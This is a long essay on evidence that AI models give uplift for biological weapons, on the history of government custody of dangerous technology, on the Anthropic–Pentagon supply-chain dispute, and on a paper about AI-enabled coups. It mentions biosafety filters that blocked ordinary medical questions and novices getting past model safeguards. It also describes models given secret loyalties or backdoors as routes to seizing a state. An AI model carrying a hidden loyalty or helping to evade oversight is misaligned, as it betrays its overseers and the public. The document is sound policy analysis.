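The first uplift studies were reassuring. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had teams at RAND plan an attack on paper, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. They found that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk. In the same month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half had only the internet and half also had GPT-4, which gave "at most a mild uplift". On a ten-point scale of accuracy, the biologists gained 0.88 and the students 0.25, but both gains could have been due to chance. Walsh (2024) warned against treating either study as conclusive, and RAND's had only 15 groups of three people.

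Results from knowledge tests soon became more worrying. The non-profit SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about diagnosing and fixing failed experiments. Virologists used to learn these skills mainly from colleagues. About three dozen leading experts answered questions in their own specialities, using any resource except AI and other people, and averaged 22 per cent. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94 per cent of them. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, models in the spring of 2026 scored between 55 and 61 per cent, about as well as teams of top virologists.

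The test has since become less useful for telling the best models apart. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, three recent models score between 0.55 and 0.59, and the ranking of two of them depends on the version of the test.

### The trials behind the 2025 safeguards

During 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all strengthened their biological safeguards, saying they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop a weapon. Anthropic based its decision partly on its own trials, in which people who had Claude wrote better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than people who had only the internet. The trials typically had eight to ten participants, and even the best plan in an early one contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

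Acting on that doubt was reasonable, since a filter does far less harm than an epidemic, but safeguards adopted because of doubt are not evidence of large uplift.

In 2026 Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates, who had much more training. They scored 0.64 out of 1 on a written virology task with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone. The difference was statistically significant, though graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

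### Two results in one month

Two larger studies of novices came out in February 2026 and seemed to contradict each other. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people eight sets of written and computing tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI beat novices without it on seven of the eight sets, and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

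Zhang and colleagues summarise the gain as 4.16 times greater accuracy, but that figure is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. Accuracy itself rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17, or about three and a half times, which is still a large gain. Ten people with no scientific background did most of the written tests, so the result depends heavily on how they used the models. These people often did worse than the models alone.

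Novices without AI did about as well as those with it on only one set, for which the organisers gave everyone the key scientific paper. Much of AI's benefit on the other sets may therefore have come from finding the right information. But the organisers left out part of the instructions for that set by mistake, and some models refused to help, which may also explain the lack of a gain.

At almost the same time, the non-profit Active Site published the largest bench trial so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, the participants worked four hours a day on tasks that model virus production, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus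 the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. They taught the participants only safety and how to use AI.

| Share finishing all three core tasks | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the organisers assumed beforehand | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| What outside forecasters predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| What happened | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but with only nine successes in all, one or two lucky participants could have reversed the result. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

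Other measures favoured the AI group. At each of 21 of the 22 stages the organisers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached that stage. On one routine skill, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A large effect is therefore unlikely, at least for the models of mid-2025, but a modest one is quite possible.

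The smaller trials add little evidence. The Los Alamos pilot had ten participants and found a slight advantage for AI that could have been chance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November 2026 trial in which Beam's developer compared its new model with the open-weight Kimi K3 by having 20 novices write plans. Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi K3. The trial tested Beam's marginal risk over Kimi K3, so it cannot show whether either model helps more than a search engine.

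### Why the results conflict

Most of the conflict comes from the difference between answering questions, where a person can copy a correct answer from a model, and doing lab work, where they have to carry out correct instructions by hand. Both groups in the bench trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos show good technique. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped.

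Poor advice was a problem too. Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, told the newspaper that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent errors, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. These errors make the trial less reassuring than it first appears, because manual skill changes slowly but developers can correct bad advice in the next model. Models have improved a great deal since the trial ended in August 2025.

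Skill also affects how much people gain from AI. Someone with training can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, which may be why the biologists gained more than the students in OpenAI's 2024 study. The bench trials recruited only novices, so they did not test the people who may gain most. Trained biologists who want to cause harm are much rarer than novices who do, but they need much less help.

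Sponsors also had stakes in the results. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, helped pay for Active Site's trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Scale AI, where Zhang and Knight worked, sells services to AI developers. Biosecurity groups attract more money when the danger looks greater, while a company could exaggerate the danger to impress investors or play it down to avoid expensive safeguards. Active Site protected its trial well by registering its main measure in advance and hiding from the assessors which group each sample came from, but most company trials do neither.

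### Whether hands-on skill is the real barrier

Sceptics argue that better advice will not change much, because building a weapon takes many physical steps and every one has to work. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera gives the example of seven steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success. The chance of completing all seven is below 1 per cent, and it stays low if AI helps with only a few. Olvera adds that the bench trial covered only a fraction of what a weapon would require, so even the novices who succeeded in it were a long way from having one.

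The same multiplication can increase AI's effect if AI helps with every step. If it raised the chance of success at each step from 50 to 70 per cent, the 1.4-fold gain that Hong and colleagues estimated, the chance of completing all seven steps would rise from 0.8 to 8.2 per cent. The trial found no evidence that gains multiply like this, since the estimated gain for the three core tasks together was only 1.3-fold. But if they did, modest uplift at every step could matter more than large uplift at one.

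Those who worry more reply that AI can supply some of the missing skill. A model can suggest what went wrong in a failed experiment from a photograph. In the bench trial, though, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and those who uploaded more did no better on the routine skill. Robots may matter more. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 per cent.

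A robotic laboratory removes the need for hands-on skill, but the company that runs it could check its customers and their requests, as careful DNA suppliers do. This would add a second barrier alongside order screening. Lack of hands-on skill is still an obstacle for a novice working alone, and how long it remains one will depend partly on which customers these companies accept.

### The newest models and their filters

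Anthropic uses two biological thresholds. CB-1 means a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon. CB-2 means it could stand in for the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats its recent models as having crossed CB-1, though it says it cannot be certain. It judges that none has crossed CB-2, but in June 2026 it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

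The evidence for these judgements is mostly expert opinion. Biologists who tried to misuse Mythos 5.1 gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which means it saved an expert meaningful time. Of three chemistry experts, two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it zero. They also found that its plans were overconfident and contained errors that only an experienced user would catch.

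For its next model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams work on two research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. In the results Zvi quotes from the company's report, 27 of the 32 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's plan has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Zvi agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not said what score would meet that threshold. The exercise also had no group working without the model, so it depends on people's guesses about what they could have done unaided.

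Anthropic still relies mainly on filters on its public models. In Fable 5.2, the filters send most biology research tasks to Opus 5, according to Help Net Security, and scientists can apply for access to Mythos, which is less restricted. Opus 5 scored 0.55 on the virology test and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, so switching to Opus 5 withholds little of the ability that test measures. It may withhold more help with the open-ended research that CB-2 covers, and Opus 5 has its own safeguards.

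The filters also inconvenience many people who mean no harm. In August Anthropic narrowed them after they interrupted ordinary questions about symptoms and laboratory results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut switches to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. OpenAI also plans special access for biologists working on defence. In both cases a private company decides which scientists may use the best tools for their research.

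It is hard to know how well such filters work. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, nearly 90 per cent of novices gave no sign of difficulty getting past their models' safeguards. But most of those models predated the current filters, and some novices may have had trouble without mentioning it.

### What the evidence supports

The best models now help novices a great deal with written biology tasks and save experts time. No published trial has shown that AI enables an untrained person to do the laboratory work, but the only large trial used models that are now more than a year old. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is also no public evidence that an AI agent has started or run a weapons project of its own.

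This evidence is enough to justify a legal duty to test the most capable models for biological uplift, whether their weights are open or closed. If the danger turns out to be small, the public will have lost little. A general ban on open weights would need stronger evidence. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months, so people can already download models at least as capable as those in the bench trial, and the trial suggests that such models help novices only modestly with lab work. The trial is much less reassuring about the next generation of open models, or about trained users.

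A better trial would test current models, with and without their filters, against the internet alone, and would include biology graduates as well as novices. It would also have to be larger, because by the usual formula it would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6 to 12 per cent. METR (2026) puts the cost of the first trial at $1.9 million. At the same cost per head, a trial of 700 people would cost about $9 million, or roughly two hours of Anthropic's committed spending on computing. The first trial took more than a year to organise and report, so a permanent laboratory that repeated the work with each generation of models would be more useful than another single study.

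Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab may be a suitable place to test this. It is meant to speed up medical research and to keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the government is providing £100 million and that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. Two-thirds of the money could come from companies whose models the lab would test, so it would need the right to publish its results without their consent.

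## Whether governments have been safer custodians

DNA suppliers have asked Congress to regulate their industry, and most critics of AI companies want officials to oversee those companies too. Both requests assume that the state can be trusted with more power. Opponents of state control point out that a reckless company can sell a dangerous product but cannot jail people who complain about it. A government already has police, prisons and an army, and control of the strongest AI would make each of them more powerful.

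Governments are also harder to sue. A company can avoid paying for harm that exceeds its assets, but a government can avoid paying even when it has the money. Americans can sue the federal government for negligence only where Congress has consented, and the 1946 law that gives this consent exempts decisions within an official's discretion. In 1984 a federal judge found that the government had negligently failed to protect people living downwind of its nuclear tests in Nevada, and awarded damages to some cancer victims and their families. Three years later an appeals court threw out the awards because the officials had been exercising their discretion. Congress did not set up a compensation fund for the victims until 1990.

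Customers can leave a company within days, while voters can vote a government out only every few years and cannot judge an accident that officials have classified. Companies keep secrets too. OpenAI, for example, took 84 days to tell the Australian government about an intrusion by its agent. But only a state can prosecute someone for espionage when they reveal its accidents.

### A weapons programme behind a treaty

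In 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons, and in 1972 governments signed a convention that bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling them. The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Diplomats spent more than six years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheating and would expose military and commercial secrets.

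The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. It ran much of the work through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officials presented as a civilian drug industry. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director until he left for the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that the network had employed more than 30,000 people. He also wrote that the country had stockpiled smallpox by the tonne, even though a Soviet health official had proposed the worldwide campaign to eradicate the disease in 1958. Specialists dispute some of his details, but President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

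In April 1979 people in southern Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The KGB, the Soviet security police, took the hospital records, but two pathologists hid tissue samples and autopsy notes. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues could investigate only after the Soviet Union collapsed. They reported 77 cases and 66 deaths in *Science* in 1994. Most of the victims had been living or working in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory on 2 April. Animals had died along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The team calculated that the laboratory might have released less than a gram of spores.

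In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet military had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, where he had been the regional Communist Party chief at the time. Some other members of the Biological Weapons Convention had suspected this since 1980, but they had no way to make the Soviet Union open the laboratory.

The 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk is the strongest evidence against trusting a state with dangerous biology. But the Soviet Union was a dictatorship with no independent courts or newspapers, and an elected government would find it harder to hide 66 deaths in a city. Governments have also shown restraint. Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, while no company has given up an entire class of profitable technology.

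### Anthrax from an army laboratory

In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI first concentrated on Steven Hatfill, a former army scientist, who was innocent and later won a $5.8 million settlement. It then compared the spores with more than 1,000 laboratory samples and found the same combination of mutations in eight. Investigators traced all eight to one flask at the army's research institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The flask was in the care of Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, and the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that he had acted alone.

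The case against Ivins never went before a jury. In 2011 a committee of the National Academies concluded that the genetic findings were consistent with the FBI's account but could not by themselves prove where the spores came from. More than 100 people had access to material from the flask. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticised the FBI's statistical methods. Some of Ivins's colleagues never believed he carried out the attacks.

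The FBI concluded that a vetted government scientist with decades of experience sent the 2001 anthrax letters, the deadliest biological attack in American history. Studies of whether AI could help a novice make a weapon do not measure the risk from experts like him. Even if he was innocent, the spores almost certainly descended from a government stock.

In 2015, a private laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax in a sample that an army site in Utah had sent out as dead. The army had been shipping such samples to dozens of laboratories for about a decade.

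### Promoting and regulating at once

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take control of nuclear weapons from the army. The commission made and tested the weapons, and from 1954 it also had to encourage a private nuclear power industry and license its reactors. Its five commissioners were therefore responsible both for getting reactors built and for refusing to license unsafe ones.

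The Atomic Energy Commission's record on its own activities was poor. In December 1949 engineers at Hanford, its plutonium plant in Washington State, deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine to test equipment for detecting Soviet plants. People living nearby found out in 1986. After thousands of sheep died near the Nevada test site in 1953, the commission denied that fallout was the cause, and the ranchers sued and lost. In 1982 the judge who had ruled against them concluded that the government had deceived his court, but an appeals court overruled him.

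In hearings that began in 1972, some of the government's own engineers said they doubted that reactors' emergency cooling systems would work as well as the Atomic Energy Commission assumed. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave its licensing work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Critics still say the new agency is too close to the industry, and the industry says it makes reactors too expensive to build.

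AI policy risks repeating the original arrangement, in which one body both promoted and oversaw a technology. The US Commerce Department examines frontier models through its testing centre and also promotes exports of American AI. A licensing authority would need to be separate from export promotion and from any public shareholding in AI companies.

Governments have also failed to keep nuclear weapons and materials secure. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding, and the public did not see his memo until 2013. In August 2007 airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Nobody noticed for about 36 hours. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters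 cut through the fences of a Tennessee plant guarded by private contractors and reached the building that stores weapons-grade uranium.

However, no accident with a nuclear weapon has caused a nuclear explosion in 80 years, and nobody is known to have stolen a complete weapon. After the 2007 flight and another mistake, Defense Secretary Robert Gates dismissed both the civilian head of the air force and its top general. The dismissals were more accountability than most people would expect, but they were possible only because officers had told journalists about the flight.

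### Licensing aircraft and medicines

Governments do much better when they license somebody else's dangerous product. Suleyman's favourite example is aviation. An American manufacturer needs federal approval for an airliner's design, for the factory and for each aircraft built there. Airlines and pilots also need licences. If a plane crashes, a separate agency investigates and publishes its findings. That agency has no power over the rules, so it has no past decisions to defend. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them.

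Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines and airlines' fear of crashes explain part of this improvement, but licensing at least did not prevent it. The system's worst recent failure was the pair of Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people after regulators had left much of the checking to Boeing. China grounded the plane two days before the United States did, which is an argument for having more than one regulator.

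US regulation of medicines began with a weak power to object and became a licensing system. In 1937 a company sold a liquid antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent, killing about 100 people. A 1938 law required companies to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a new drug before selling it, but the drug could go on sale if officials did not object in time. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a new examiner at the FDA, kept asking for better safety data and refused to let the application through. By late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia had realised that the drug caused severe birth defects. More than 10,000 babies were affected worldwide. At least 17 of them were in the United States, mostly because the company had given doctors samples for testing. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug worked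 and to wait for explicit approval before selling it.

Drug regulation protects patients from harmful drugs, but it can also keep useful ones from them. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 US drug law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Others replied that the law was only part of the reason, because the number had also fallen in Britain, which did not have the same law. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters because patients were dying while they waited for drugs, and officials later sped up approvals for serious diseases. People who die for lack of a drug are much harder to count than people killed by one, so a regulator has more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one. An AI licensing authority would have the same bias, which would be useful if it helped prevent an epidemic but harmful if it delayed a cure.

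Sverdlovsk and aviation show how governments do two different jobs, holding dangerous material and overseeing companies. At Sverdlovsk, Hanford and Fort Detrick, officials held the material, and the people who should have checked them worked for the same government. An airline or a drug company holds its own product while officials check it, and newspapers, courts and rival companies watch both the company and the officials. The history of secret weapons programmes is therefore strong evidence against a single government AI project but only weak evidence against licensing private developers.

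The comparison is not quite fair to governments, because they kept the most dangerous technologies for themselves and left the safer ones to companies. A private anthrax weapons industry would presumably have been worse. Aviation's success may also be hard to repeat with AI, because regulators learned from hundreds of crashes, which would not be possible with a single catastrophe.

### Whom the rules serve

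In the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually get the regulation they want and shape it to suit themselves. A rule worth a billion dollars to one company may cost each of its customers only a few dollars, so the company sends lobbyists and the customers don't. Regulators also depend on companies for information, and some hope to work for them later. In 1995 the FDA approved the painkiller OxyContin with a label stating that the drug's slow release was believed to reduce abuse. The FDA medical examiner who oversaw the approval later took a job with the drug's maker, Purdue.

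Aviation has had a captured regulator as well as a successful one. From 1938 a separate agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly between American states and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies to enter the market and approved none. Congress ended these controls in 1978 but kept the safety licences, and flying kept getting safer. Licensing therefore does not have to protect established companies, but it easily can if officials also decide how many competitors the market needs.

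Critics suspect AI companies of wanting a regulator that would shield them from competition, as the Civil Aeronautics Board shielded established airlines. When Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, a *Las Vegas Review-Journal* editorial reprinted in the Times Leader described his plan as a move from "the old playbook of regulatory capture". It argued that industry-approved rules would make today's leaders nearly permanent and could protect them from liability when their agents did damage.

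The companies' defenders can reply that most proposals apply only to the few developers that spend the most on computing power, so start-ups would be exempt. The companies asking for these rules would also bear the costs. This is a good answer to complaints about audits and safety tests, but a weaker one for Amodei's plan to limit the speed of progress, because a limit that starts today would preserve today's ranking of companies. Letting smaller developers catch up before the limit applied to them would reduce this problem but increase the number of companies near the frontier.

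AI companies can capture regulation by keeping it weak as well as by raising barriers to entry. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the donors who put more than $100 million behind a political group set up in 2025 to fight strict AI rules. Anthropic's draft bill raises the same suspicion because its evaluators would be self-certified.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each wanted

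Officials can be too hostile to a company as well as too friendly to it, as they are under capture. In 2026 officials were so hostile to one company that a federal judge found they had broken the law. The facts below come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. Their terms allowed uses denied to ordinary customers, including offensive hacking, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, or change the model or shut it down once it was in use. The Pentagon did not regard the limits as a security risk at that stage. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance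 after 18 months of checks, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law was not written for the amount of surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the military move to another supplier if it disagreed.

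The Pentagon held that elected leaders and their appointees decide how to fight, and that a supplier should not add limits to those in the law. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, Anthropic said at a meeting in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. That account helped the Pentagon's case, because no commander would want to make such a call during a battle.

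On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Amodei's concerns were understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

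Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military up to six months to phase them out. Soon afterwards Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. His formal letter arrived on 4 March. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and written, "I think we are very close here."

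### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law, Section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Did Anthropic fit the law's definition of a risk? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
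| Why did Hegseth act? | To punish the company for its criticism | Because contract negotiations had failed |
| Who won? | Anthropic | The Pentagon |

Judge Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and gone beyond the law. The whole official rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, written after two of the three measures had been taken. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin pointed out that officials had kept working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which they would have been unlikely to do with a suspected saboteur. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Military Times, 2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

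The Washington court was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, weighing a limited financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military supplies "during an active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that what mattered under the law was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic trains limits into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would add more.

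The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently. Section 3252 refers to the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system. The 2018 law covers anyone who may sabotage it "or otherwise manipulate" it, and the Washington judges decided that manipulation need not be malicious. But the courts also disagreed about Hegseth's motives, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out, and the difference in wording doesn't explain that. The law firm asks whether a logistics contractor that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would now count as a supply-chain risk.

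The third Washington judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. She wrote in her dissent, quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her reading seems the better one, because a saboteur hides what a product will do and Anthropic had put its limits in the contract.

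For now, the Pentagon may bar Claude from its own work and its contractors' work, while the rest of the government may use it. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

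### A case that both sides cite

Opponents of state control say the dispute shows what officials do with power over an AI company. Marc Andreessen mocked the other side by writing that everyone who had favoured government control of AI now opposed it. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who has long called for more oversight, replied for 80,000 Hours in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026). He compared himself to someone who wants a fire chief to be able to close streets, but objects when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes to let people through. The analogy answers the charge of hypocrisy but not the worry behind it, that people who create such a power can't choose who will later hold it.

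Critics of private control cite the same events as a case of a company overruling an elected government. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He noted that even a term banning the targeting of innocent civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* similarly argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

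Wiblin accepts that this could be a good reason to end the contract, but he argues that democracy does not require anyone to sell the government whatever it wants on the government's terms. He adds that the Pentagon soon accepted the same termination conditions from OpenAI that it had called intolerable from Anthropic. In a poll he cites, nearly twice as many Americans supported AI companies restricting military use as said the military should be able to use the tools however it wanted.

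The analyst Ben Thompson thought the morality hardly mattered. He wrote that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company" (quoted in Gruber 2026). This prediction is plausible. But if the government had feared a private power as great as its own, it would have gone after every frontier developer. It punished only one, and signed a deal with that company's main rival within hours.

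That deal also shows how little one company's refusal can protect the public. Anthropic could decline to help with surveillance, but it could not stop another supplier from agreeing, and its limits would have ended if its managers had changed their minds. The phrase "all lawful uses" matters so much because Congress has passed few laws on what the military may do with AI. If Congress prohibited AI-assisted mass surveillance of Americans, the ban would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought, and the public would not have to rely on executives to refuse.

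### How a small group could take over a state

Seizing a country by force has always required the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep the ministries running, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

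They describe three ways in which this could happen:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to them and not to the law.
- Someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, which it would keep as it spread through the army and the government, and even helped to build its successors.
- A few people could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

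The culprit could be a president, a general or the head of an AI company. A president is best placed to use AI that is openly loyal to him, because he already commands the army, while a company's executives are best placed to plant a secret loyalty in it. The fear of "hidden biases or backdoors" that Michael expressed in his memo was therefore reasonable in general, although the government had no evidence that Anthropic had planted any.

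Nobody has attempted such a coup, and the argument depends on AI much more reliable than today's agents, which still need human supervision for most long tasks. It also depends on the replacement going far enough before anybody objects. Robots would have to replace much of an army, which would be slow and visible. Police surveillance and hacking don't need robots, so trouble is likely to appear there first.

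Davidson and his colleagues recommend much the same checks for governments and companies:

1. Developers and governments publish rules for how their AI may behave, including that it must refuse to help anyone seize power illegally.
2. Independent auditors examine models for hidden loyalties, and strong security stops insiders from tampering with them.
3. No small group gets exclusive use of the most powerful systems. Several bodies, such as Congress, the courts and rival agencies, have access as well.
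4. Officials and legislators can see what frontier developers are building and how they use their computing power.
5. Governments avoid merging AI development into one project unless another danger makes it necessary, and design any such project to resist a coup.

Company trusts and boards do little of this, since they oversee only their own company and cannot monitor a ministry. Buying from several suppliers would help, because a secret loyalty in one model would not affect every model. But it would also add a security risk, since each extra supplier gives foreign spies another target.

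The first recommendation is hard to reconcile with the ruling in Washington. The judges treated built-in limits that could stop a model from doing what the Pentagon considers authorised as grounds for suspicion, and training a model to refuse to help with a coup creates such a limit. A president attempting a coup would claim that his orders were lawful. Congress could remove the conflict by listing the refusals that every military AI system must have and letting independent auditors confirm that a model has those refusals and no hidden ones.
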